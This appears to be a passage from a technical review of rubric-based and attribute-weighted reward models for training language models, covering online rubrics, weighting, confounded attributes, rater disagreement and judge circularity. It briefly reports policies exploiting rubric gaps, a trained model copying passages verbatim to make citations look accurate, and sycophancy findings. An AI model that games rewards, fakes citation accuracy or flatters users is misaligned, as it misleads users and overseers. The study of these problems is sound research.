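A rubric written before training cannot anticipate everything the policy will do, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy can learn to exploit the gaps. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that adds irrelevant chemistry gets the same full score as one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

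One method adds criteria at every training step. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the system adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric. Inverse Constitutional AI also derives criteria from pairs of responses, but it uses pairs in which a rater has marked the better response, whereas in this method o3-mini chooses which differences to reward.

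Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the training error. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum over all relevant criteria, including some that the rubric lacks. The gap between the ideal policy update and the actual one is then at most the total weight of the missing criteria times a factor that depends on the policy. Adding a criterion lowers this bound only if the criterion belongs in the true reward and has the right weight.

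In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics to 55.0%. The length-corrected win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the larger gain may reflect longer responses. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Deriving criteria from single responses instead of pairs gave 48.1% on AlpacaEval and 33.6% on GPQA-Diamond.

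The model that writes a rubric for a research question may also not know the answer. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and write reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 used web search results to write a rubric for most questions, and these criteria were kept throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 also read the trained model's latest reports and the sources that model had found, then added criteria for new strengths and faults. One fault was copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate.

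To keep the list short, the system drops any added criterion on which all the reports get the same score, and keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviation. These criteria best separate the current reports, but they may not be the most important. For example, if every report meets an added safety criterion, the system drops it, and the policy could later violate it without penalty until GPT-4.1 proposed it again.

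Shao and colleagues compared fixed rubrics over 500 training steps. The policy's average over four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general instruction for all questions, to 55.6 with rubrics written without a search, and to 56.7 with rubrics based on a search. In longer runs, adding criteria during training improved the average by up to two more points. Using Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, in place of the GPT-4.1 models lowered the average by only 1.3 points after 1,000 steps, so the method does not depend on a stronger model to write and apply the rubrics.

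*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics because criteria stop distinguishing between responses once the policy fully satisfies them. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy itself researches and writes the rubrics. *EvoRS* (2026) observes that such methods mostly change the criteria but not the rules for scoring and combining them.

### Adding up criteria or giving one overall score

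Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula combined the marks into a weighted sum. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating did better overall across their medical and science tests, and it produced the rubric scores in the HealthBench table above. The researchers describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle but easier to interpret.

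A weighted sum can give a high score to a response that fails an essential criterion, as the bicarbonate rubric shows. Its two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall have a total weight of 5.3. A response that recommends the wrong dose but satisfies everything else earns 4.3, or 81%, even though the instructions to the rubric writer say that a response missing an essential criterion is invalid. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a weighted sum assumes each criterion contributes independently of the others. A judge that reads the whole rubric can instead treat the wrong dose as disqualifying.

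The single rating hides how the judge weighed the criteria. Its advantage may also shrink with better rubrics, as it did when Clifford and colleagues improved the principles they had extracted from preference data.

Changing only how verdicts are combined into a score seems to matter little. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and compared a plain sum with weighted and hierarchical versions. None was consistently better.

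*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) analyses another problem, which arises when judges give probabilities instead of yes or no. Suppose a judge gives "has a heading" a probability of 0.95 when it is true and 0.05 when it is false, but gives "the reasoning is sound" only 0.6 when it is true and 0.4 when it is false. If the two criteria have equal weights, adding a heading raises the reward 4.5 times as much as fixing the reasoning, even though the judge rates the correct answer as more likely every time.

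### Assigned and fitted weights

In a compositional preference model, each weight is an estimate of how much an attribute changes the odds that a rater will choose a response, and new choices can prove it wrong. A rubric weight of 5 is a model's or an expert's judgment of how important a criterion is, not a prediction that can be tested against raters' choices.

Weights are hard to fit when each prompt has its own criteria. A rubric with seven criteria has seven weights, but a preference dataset usually contains only one comparison per prompt. A developer could instead fit one weight for each label, such as "essential" or "optional", across all prompts. Gunjal and colleagues set their label weights by hand and leave learned weights to future work. In their instructions to the model that writes the rubrics, a pitfall has at most two fifths of the weight of an essential criterion, but in their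 experiments it has nine tenths. They did not use human choices to decide between the two weightings.

Fitting also corrects for flaws in the criteria. A regression splits the weight between overlapping criteria and tends to give less weight to a criterion that the judge scores unreliably, while assigned weights do neither. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example with equal weights in which a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) adds that equal weights treat judgments of tone as no less reliable than judgments of length.

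It is unclear how much is lost in practice by assigning weights to rubric items instead of fitting them to people's choices. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the assigned weights did not help. That test did not include fitted weights.

If raters score the same attributes on every prompt, a few comparisons can at least narrow the range of acceptable weights. Suppose a rater finds one response more accurate and another more concise by the same margin, and prefers the accurate one. That choice rules out any weights that favour concision over accuracy. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested this approach on 80 raters with up to eight comparisons each. If no weights fit all of a rater's choices, a weighted sum of those attributes cannot describe their preferences. Weights that did fit still had to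 be checked separately against the rater's other choices.

### Use by AI developers in 2026

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call training on rubrics "a standard way" to improve language models on tasks without checkable answers. Several of these researchers work at Scale AI, which also produced *Rubrics as Rewards* and the work on online rubrics.

The *DR Tulu* report, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, describes the full training of a released model. The main reward came from rubrics, with smaller rewards for correct formatting, searching and citations. A test run without the citation reward did about as well, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the rubrics.

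Li and colleagues list two other open models, Baichuan-M2 and Rubicon-preview, as rubric-based. They cite the technical reports for the Chinese models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in support of rubric-based evaluation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that Rubicon-preview was better than its base model on several open-ended tests but worse at following precise instructions. The paper recommends combining rubric scores with an overall score and with programs that check exact requirements.

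These reports show that developers of open models train on rubrics, usually together with other rewards, but they don't show how much OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rely on them. OpenAI uses rubrics for evaluation in HealthBench, but this is not evidence that it trains on them.

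## Whether learned weights show what people value

The weights in a rubric are someone's opinion about what matters, while fitted weights are estimated from people's choices and so can seem to measure what people value. On that reading, a regression that gives "enough detail" a weight of 0.24 and "not repetitive" a weight of 0.01 would suggest that raters care a lot about detail and hardly at all about repetition.

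A fitted weight describes something narrower. It estimates how much the log-odds of winning rise when a response scores one standard deviation higher on this attribute and the same on every other listed attribute, in one particular dataset. Getting from there to a claim about people's values takes several assumptions:

- The score measures what the attribute's name describes.
- The list does not leave out something else that raters care about and that tends to accompany this attribute.
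- The responses differed enough on the attribute for raters to express a preference about it.
- Raters broadly agree, so that an average describes most of them.
- The attribute itself influenced the choices and did not merely accompany whatever did.

### Two sets of weights from the same choices

Go and colleagues fitted their compositional preference model to HH-RLHF twice, once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from Flan-T5-XL. The prompts, responses and human choices were the same both times, so the raters' values cannot explain any difference between the two sets of weights. The table names each attribute by what a high score means, so "biased" appears as "Is not biased".

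| A high score means that the response | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Is helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Gives enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Is factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Is easy to read | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Is long | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Is specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Is not biased | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Is relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Is easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
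| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Is not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
| Is not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Grasps the user's intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Considers the user's individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

Read literally, the GPT-3.5 weights suggest that people want helpful, detailed and readable answers, while the Flan-T5 weights suggest that the same people dislike readable answers, barely care about helpfulness, and care most about having their context considered.

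Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent, except for a few features. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.27. It rises to 0.71 without helpfulness, readability and context, which fits their description, but the attribute with the largest weight in each column is among those three. Detail, factuality and specificity have similar weights in both columns.

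Even when the two scorers agree, it isn't safe to read the weights literally. Both sets give a slightly negative weight to considering the user's individual preferences, which is unlikely to mean that people want their preferences ignored. A response that considers them probably already scores higher on helpfulness and context, and the weight reflects only the effect that remains after those attributes are counted. Go and colleagues report no margins of error for the weights, so the true values could also be zero.

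An attribute can be informative even if its weight is small. With Flan-T5-XL as the scorer, helpfulness has a weight of only 0.037, yet selecting responses by helpfulness scores alone worked nearly as well as using all 14 attributes. The other scores evidently contain much of the same information, and the regression assigned the weight to them instead.

### Correlated attributes

Most of the 14 attributes correlate positively with one another, and correlation makes individual weights unreliable. Take an ordinary linear regression on two standardized attributes whose correlation is r. The variance of each fitted weight, meaning how much it would vary from one sample to another, is

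Var = s² / (n(1 − r²)),

where n is the number of observations and s² is the variance of the noise in the outcome. If the attributes are uncorrelated, 1/(1 − r²) is 1. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.33, and at 0.9 it is 5.3. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of 2.3. Logistic regression behaves in roughly the same way.

A regression can separate the effects of two attributes only by using cases where they don't vary together. If readable answers are nearly always easy to understand, few pairs show which of the two qualities raters responded to. A developer would need 5.3 times as many pairs to estimate each weight as precisely as with uncorrelated attributes.

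When two attributes have a strong positive correlation, a regression can estimate the sum of their weights well, but it estimates how that sum is split between them far less precisely. Suppose each weight would have a standard error of 0.03 if the attributes were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.07 for each weight and 0.13 for the difference between them, but only 0.03 for their sum.

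"Easy to read" and "easy to understand" are nearly the same question. When Flan-T5-XL scores the responses, their weights are −0.120 and 0.124, which sum to 0.004, so a response one standard deviation better on both gains almost nothing. Adding the weights avoids the odd conclusion that raters like understandable text but dislike readable text. The results still differ between the two scorers, because the sum is 0.253 with GPT-3.5.

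Chance is unlikely to explain the 0.30 gap between the two readability weights. With 20,000 pairs, the standard error of a weight should be roughly 0.01 for an uncorrelated attribute and 0.03 at a correlation of 0.9. More likely, the two scorers measure different things under the same name. Flan-T5-XL is a small model, and it may give high readability scores to fragments with almost no content.

### Omitted attributes

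A different error arises when the list leaves something out. Suppose raters care about detail and about a confident tone, but only detail is on the list. In a linear regression, the fitted weight for detail is on average

b₁ + b₂d,

where b₁ and b₂ are the true weights of detail and tone, and d is the average rise in confidence that accompanies a one-unit rise in detail. If the true weights are 0.2 and 0.3 and d is 0.5, the fitted weight for detail is 0.35. If raters instead disliked a confident tone, with a weight of −0.5, detail would get a weight of −0.05 even though raters like it. Collecting more pairs reduces the error that correlation causes, but it does nothing about this one.

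An early regression of this kind included a partial check for omitted attributes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied whether human feedback encourages assistants to tell users what they want to hear. Claude 2 suggested possible attributes, and the researchers merged similar ones. GPT-4 then compared 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, recording which response had more of each of 23 attributes or that the two were similar. The researchers then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, starting from the assumption that every weight is close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

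The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). No single attribute changed a response's predicted chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the most predictive attributes. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

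Sharma and colleagues originally used separate attributes for matching beliefs the user stated and matching beliefs the user implied. The estimated weights of the two tended to move in opposite directions, which suggests that the regression could not separate their effects, so the researchers report only the combined effect. They also refitted the model on six subsets of the data, and again after hiding one attribute at a time. Matching the user's beliefs was always among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. Hiding attributes shows how much the weights depend on the ones the researchers had thought of, but an attribute missing from their list could change the weights more.

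*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024) applied a similar regression to conversations between real users and chatbots, and compared people's preferences with those of 32 language models. People seemed less sensitive to errors than advanced models such as GPT-4 Turbo, favoured responses that supported their own stances, and disliked it when a model admitted its limits.

The weight on accuracy may be low because people don't care about errors or because they don't notice them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) argues that raters look for shortcuts, and so rely more on surface qualities such as fluency than on qualities that take effort to check, such as factuality. A person who chose a fluent but false answer might be dismayed to learn that it was false. In that case, the low weight would describe the person's choice correctly but not what they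 value.

Weights fitted to a language model's choices are a poor substitute for weights fitted to people's. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that all three models it tested favoured responses that focused on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes rather than flexibility, while people tended to choose against those responses.

### When one name covers two behaviours

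Sharma and colleagues scored agreement with the user by having GPT-4 judge which response better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs." Giving a vegetarian recipe to a user who mentions being vegetarian isn't sycophantic, but it would count in the same way as warmly endorsing a user's false claim.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two cases. They prompted a language model to judge whether the user's claim is valid, then place the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's on about 92% of test items. They applied this grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors who compare chatbots on its website, and Community Alignment collects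 choices among four responses from raters in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equal | Preferred response agrees less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. The conclusion fits HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the 2023 finding, where the gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the gap there was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 points for invalid moral ones. In Community Alignment, raters leaned slightly against agreement with invalid moral claims.

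A single weight on "agrees with the user" averages over all these cases. A positive weight learned from HH-RLHF may mostly reflect raters who rightly preferred a response that confirmed something true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on such data could still learn to reward agreement in general.

### What's In My Human Feedback

So far, every list of attributes has depended on someone thinking of them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead look for the ways in which the two responses in a pair actually differ. They presented the work at ICLR in 2026. The method has three steps:

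1. **Find differences.** An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the result with 32 features, of which about four are active for each pair. The sign of a feature shows which response has more of it.
2. **Name them.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in a short phrase. A smaller model then applies this description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if those labels correlate significantly with its values.
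3. **Relate them to choices.** A logistic regression predicts the rater's choice from one feature and the difference in length. The main result is the change in win rate, which is how much more often a response should win when it has more of the feature than its rival and the lengths are the same.

The third step treats each feature separately and holds only length constant. This avoids the unstable weights of a joint regression, but each estimate then includes the effects of whatever usually occurs with the feature. In a separate check, Movva and colleagues fitted the ten strongest features together for each of five datasets, and 47 of the 50 features remained statistically significant. They say they cannot be sure any feature causes people's choices.

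They applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. To see how much the features capture, they used all of them to predict choices on five of the datasets and compared the results with those of a fine-tuned three-billion-parameter reward model. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing.

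That average covers a wide range, from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF. The named features therefore capture most of what can be predicted about Arena votes but miss most of what the reward model learned from HH-RLHF. Much of the loss occurs before the features are introduced, since a regression on all 1,536 numbers also did poorly on HH-RLHF, with an AUC of 0.647 against the reward model's 0.789.

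The type of attribute probably helps explain why 23 attributes matched a large preference model on HH-RLHF in 2023 while 32 features fell far short. For the 23 attributes, GPT-4 judged which response was "better written" or "more informative", which is close to judging which is better. Movva and colleagues asked for concrete descriptions and ruled out phrases like "is helpful". Concrete features show more about the reasons for a choice, but they may predict it less well.

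A second check used the reasons that raters in Community Alignment wrote for their choices, which the method does not use. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether any of the four active features appeared in the rater's explanation. It found a match for 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones. (A caption in the paper gives 59.9% and 33.7%.) The judge was told to ignore the direction of a feature's effect, so a rater who liked the sustainability advice would count as a match for a feature that lowers the win rate. The check shows that the features often concern what raters noticed, but it does not test the signs of the effects.

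Three outside machine-learning researchers also reviewed the 47 significant features. By majority, they found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding the raters' preferences.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference for an attribute is measurable if the two responses in a pair differ on that attribute often enough for people's choices to be informative. It is expressed if the attribute predicts those choices. If every response in a dataset is polite, the regression cannot give politeness a meaningful weight, however much people value it.

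What can be measured from a preference dataset depends largely on how its developers generated the responses. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. Community Alignment's responses came from one model that the developers had prompted for four answers with diverse values, so they differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Developers can examine such differences before paying for labels.

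A standardized weight also depends on how much responses vary on the attribute. Suppose each extra point on a factuality scale from 1 to 10 always raises the log-odds of winning by 0.05. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3.5, the weight is 0.175. If a better assistant writes the responses and nearly all of them are accurate, the standard deviation might fall to 1 and the weight to 0.05. Someone comparing the two weights might conclude that people cared less about accuracy, even though each point has the same effect as before.

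In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability and eco-friendly options had a win rate 34 points lower, one of the largest effects in the dataset. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability had little to do with the requests. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and got a response insisting that sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices. Another asked how to build a website and got advice about hosting powered by renewable energy. The raters do not seem to be hostile to environmental concerns, since 75% described themselves as politically in the centre or on the left.

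Under this explanation, raters disliked irrelevant advice, and much of that advice concerned the environment because the responses had been written to express different values. A reward model trained on the data could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it. The explanation is based on reading examples, and the paper does not test it directly by estimating the effect separately for prompts where sustainability is relevant.

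### Opposite preferences in different datasets

To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features and had a language model label them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Several effects changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stressed harms raised it on Reddit but lowered it on Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature.

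Learned weights differ between datasets partly because the raters are different people and partly because they were doing different tasks. Reddit users vote for entertainment as well as advice, while paid raters follow instructions. Developers commonly mix such datasets. Fitting one set of weights to the mixture may give jokes a weight near zero, even though neither group is indifferent to them.

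People's dislikes may be more stable across tasks than their likes. *DecipherPref* (2023), which analysed human judgments released by OpenAI, found that the most favoured factors varied across tasks and genres. The least favoured factors, which were excessive brevity, straying from the point and made-up facts, were more consistent.

### Disagreement among raters

Raters can also disagree within a dataset. If half want lists and half want paragraphs, with equal strength, the fitted weight for format is zero even though everyone cares about it. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) notes that human evaluators tend to have individual preferences, whereas a language model that labels a whole dataset is a single evaluator.

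Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much the weights vary between people. They assumed that each rater's weight for a feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ, so a larger τ means that raters differ more in how they weigh that feature.

Raters disagreed most about whether to use paragraphs or bulleted lists. The mean weight on paragraphs was −0.37, and the standard deviation was 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. On average, raters preferred lists, and using paragraphs lowered the win rate by 48 points. But a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation extends well above zero. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs, and an assistant trained on the average would give them lists instead.

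For sustainability, the mean was −0.28 and the standard deviation was 0.22. The same calculation suggests that about 10% of raters favoured responses that mentioned it. The effect also varied with raters' country and politics, so irrelevance may not fully explain the 34-point drop.

One remedy is to fit personal weights for a few harmless features and leave the rest fixed. Doing this for paragraphs and lists alone, with up to 16 conversations per rater, raised AUC by as much as 1.1 points. The gain is small, but the method lets a developer personalize formatting without also personalizing political content.

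### Good predictions from doubtful weights

A reward model can predict well despite the problems with its individual weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed attempts to predict outcomes such as students' grades from a few numerical measures. Weighted sums of these measures often predicted better than experts' judgment, even when the weights were all equal or were chosen at random with the right signs. Dawes concluded that picking the right variables matters much more than weighting them precisely.

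Correlation between attributes helps explain this. If two attributes have a correlation of 0.9, a reward that weights them equally has a correlation of 0.97 with a reward that uses only one of them. For normally distributed scores, the two rewards would choose the same response in about 93% of pairs. The results of Sprejer and colleagues are consistent with this, since fitted linear weights predicted their target ratings only a little better than a plain average did.

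If very different weights give almost the same predictions, a model's high accuracy is weak evidence that its particular weights reflect what people care about, although this is a common argument for trusting them. The same robustness helps anyone who wants a working reward.

### Using weights to clean and correct data

A developer may not need to know what people value. Movva and colleagues point out that reward models learn from correlations whether or not they are causal. A strong correlation in the data is therefore a useful warning about what a reward model might learn.

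Refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature on Chatbot Arena, lowering the win rate by 31 points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, the losing response had often correctly refused a toxic request while the winning one complied. The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and accuracy on everything else stayed about the same.

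The researchers did not need to know whether raters disliked refusals themselves or wanted the content in the other response. The feature identified the pairs, and the researchers decided that a reward model should not learn from those choices. They based this decision on their own view of what an assistant should do, not on the weights. Relabelling also changed chatbot rankings based on Arena votes, moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points.

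Changing a weight by hand requires more care when attributes overlap, because removing a penalty can create a bonus. Suppose a developer notices that the Flan-T5 version of the compositional model penalizes readable answers, and sets the negative weight on readability to zero. That weight had been offsetting the weight of 0.124 on "easy to understand", so a response that is one standard deviation better on both attributes now gains 0.124 instead of 0.004. It is safer to adjust the weights of closely related attributes together and check how the ranking of real responses changes.

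### Changing one attribute at a time

The most direct way to test whether raters value an attribute is to change only that attribute. For readability, a researcher could rewrite a set of answers in plainer language, keeping the facts and length the same, and ask people which version they prefer. If they chose the plainer version clearly more than half the time, the positive weight on readability would have the right sign.

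*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to add more of one attribute. Because rewriting can introduce other changes, the model then rewrote the result to remove the attribute, and the researchers compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute.

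People chose the more agreeable version only about half the time, so adding agreement to an otherwise similar response made little difference to them. Language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. The human result differs from the 2023 regression, in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. The comparison is loose, because the edited responses often flattered the user openly and the questions were artificial. The results may also differ because, in natural data, responses that match the user's beliefs are better in other ways the 23 attributes did not capture.

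Across the five attributes, the average correlation between having more of the attribute and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Reward models came closest to people on lists. In the reward models' training data, when only one response had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models preferred the edited version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and disagreed with the majority of human judges in only about 15%.

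Controlled edits cannot always change one attribute alone. A rewrite that adds jargon may also make a text harder to follow, and no editor can make a false answer true without changing its content. The result also applies only to the amount and kind of change that the editor made, since people may like a little more detail but dislike a lot more. A study of all 14 attributes in the compositional model, with 100 pairs per attribute and three judges per pair, would need 4,200 human judgments. This is far fewer than the 20,000 choices used to fit the weights, so the number of judgments needed is not a strong reason to rely on regression alone.

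Researchers can also intervene inside the model they train. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two of Google's Gemma models and trained a small add-on that could only strengthen or weaken sparse-autoencoder features. They trained it on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, then switched off its control over one group of features at a time. In the smaller model, removing control over style features raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while removing control over features related to honesty, safety and ethics raised it only to 2.63. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without control over the style features and to 2.67 without control over the honesty, safety and ethics features.

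This is causal evidence that the add-on relied mainly on style to fit the preference data. The preference labels in this version of UltraFeedback came from ArmoRM, so the result doesn't show that people value style over honesty.

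## The circularity of using a language model's own concepts

Researchers rely so heavily on language models to build and test attribute-based reward models that a result may reflect the language models' preferences rather than people's. ArmoRM's labels in the study by Ferrao and colleagues are one example of this problem.

A language model's own concepts can influence a reward model at three stages. When the language model proposes attributes, it is likely to propose qualities that it already picks out in text. When it scores a response for being "factually correct", the score depends on how it interprets those words. When it judges whether the reward model selects good responses, a reward model that shares its preferences will look accurate. If one language model does all three, the results could look excellent even though no person was consulted.

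Each kind of circularity needs its own remedy. For example, people can establish that the reward works by judging the selected responses, but its attribute names may still be misleading.

### Proposing what the model already notices

Clifford and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on PRISM with two models. The method extracts principles from labelled preference pairs. The principles from DeepSeek v3.1 Chat included expressing understanding of the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits. Those from GPT-4o-mini included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. Yet the two systems predicted new choices almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%. The researchers picked these two runs because the accuracies matched, to illustrate that accurate predictions do not identify a single explanation.

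The lists may differ because the models have different concepts, but chance probably played a part too. A principle such as "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures" looks like it came from a single conversation. Running the same model several times would show how much the lists vary by chance.

Testing candidate principles against raters' choices removes the ones that raters don't follow, and Findeis and colleagues found that this was the most important step in their algorithm. But the test can only reject candidates, so if raters reward something that the model never proposes, the list will lack it, however many pairs the developer collects. To avoid this circularity, someone other than the model has to supply candidates. For example, the developer could ask raters for their reasons. A tested list can still produce a useful reward without that step, but it may not contain the reasons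 behind the raters' choices.

### The Mona Lisa example

One question that Go and colleagues use to illustrate their compositional preference model asks for some history of the Mona Lisa. According to one answer, Gian Lorenzo da Sica painted it in the late 18th century. (Leonardo da Vinci painted it in the early 16th.) GPT-3.5 gave this answer a standardized factuality score of 0.278, which is above average.

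The score is a little less absurd than it sounds, because it corresponds to a mark of 5 out of 10 and the average was only about 4. Still, 1 on this scale means "egregiously incorrect", and an answer with the wrong painter and the wrong century belongs near the bottom. The paper also contains two shorter wrong answers to the same question. The marks out of 10 in the table are estimated from the spacing of the standardized scores.

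| Answer | Factuality out of 10 | Standardized factuality | Standardized detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the Louvre, attributed to Leonardo | 10 | 1.690 | 1.901 |
| By da Sica, late 18th century, with remarks on its name and "poetic" quality | 5 | 0.278 | 1.901 |
| By Leonardo, but dated 1853 and with the wrong subject | 2 | −0.569 | −0.075 |
| By Bernini, 16th century | 1 | −0.851 | −0.569 |

The Bernini answer got the lowest mark even though it has the right century. The da Sica answer is much longer than the other two wrong answers and has the same detail score as the correct one, so GPT-3.5 may have counted detail towards factuality. It may also have given credit for a mention of Leonardo, whose story supposedly inspired the painting's name. Four answers are too few to separate these explanations.

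The question about Lucifer and the morning star fits the same pattern. GPT-3.5 gave 7 out of 10 for factuality to a full sentence that falsely called Lucifer the brightest star in the sky (the morning star is the planet Venus). It gave 1 to the single word "angel", which is an inadequate answer but not a false statement about Lucifer.

The error did not change the winner on the Mona Lisa question. Based on the five attributes that Go and colleagues print, the correct answer has a 68% chance of beating the da Sica answer. If GPT-3.5 had given the da Sica answer 1 for factuality, the chance would have been 73%. The error would do more harm if the correct answer were short and scored poorly on detail.

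GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would be unlikely to misidentify the painter of the Mona Lisa. But the same problem can arise whenever a response concerns something the scorer hasn't learned.

### Whether separate criteria collapse into one impression

If detail did raise the factuality score, this would be a halo effect, in which an overall impression or one striking quality affects ratings of other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this research as a reason to have a judge mark one criterion at a time.

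Go and colleagues used a separate prompt for each attribute, but the attributes were still mostly positively correlated. Correlation alone cannot prove a halo effect, because attributes can overlap in meaning and an answer that is better in one way is often better in others.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four language models compare responses to 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena with those of a baseline model. In a single reply, each judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so the supposedly separate scores carried nearly the same information.

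The researchers also used regression to measure how much of the variation in the verdicts the five scores left unexplained. It was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and, for DeepSeek-R1-32B, about 90% without reasoning and 71% with it. They conclude that many judges do not faithfully apply their own rubric.

That conclusion may be too harsh, because the judges were told to consider how much each criterion matters for the kind of question asked. If the weights rightly vary from question to question, one regression over all the questions will explain less of the variation. A halo effect is not a full explanation either, because if one impression determined both the criterion scores and the verdict, the scores would predict the verdict well, and for DeepSeek-R1-32B they hardly did.

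A better test for halo effects first removes real differences in quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian exam-practice essays on five official competencies. A statistical model predicted each mark from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Sunkavalli then checked whether the remaining errors were correlated, as they would be if a judge that marked an essay too high on one competency also marked it too high on the others. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

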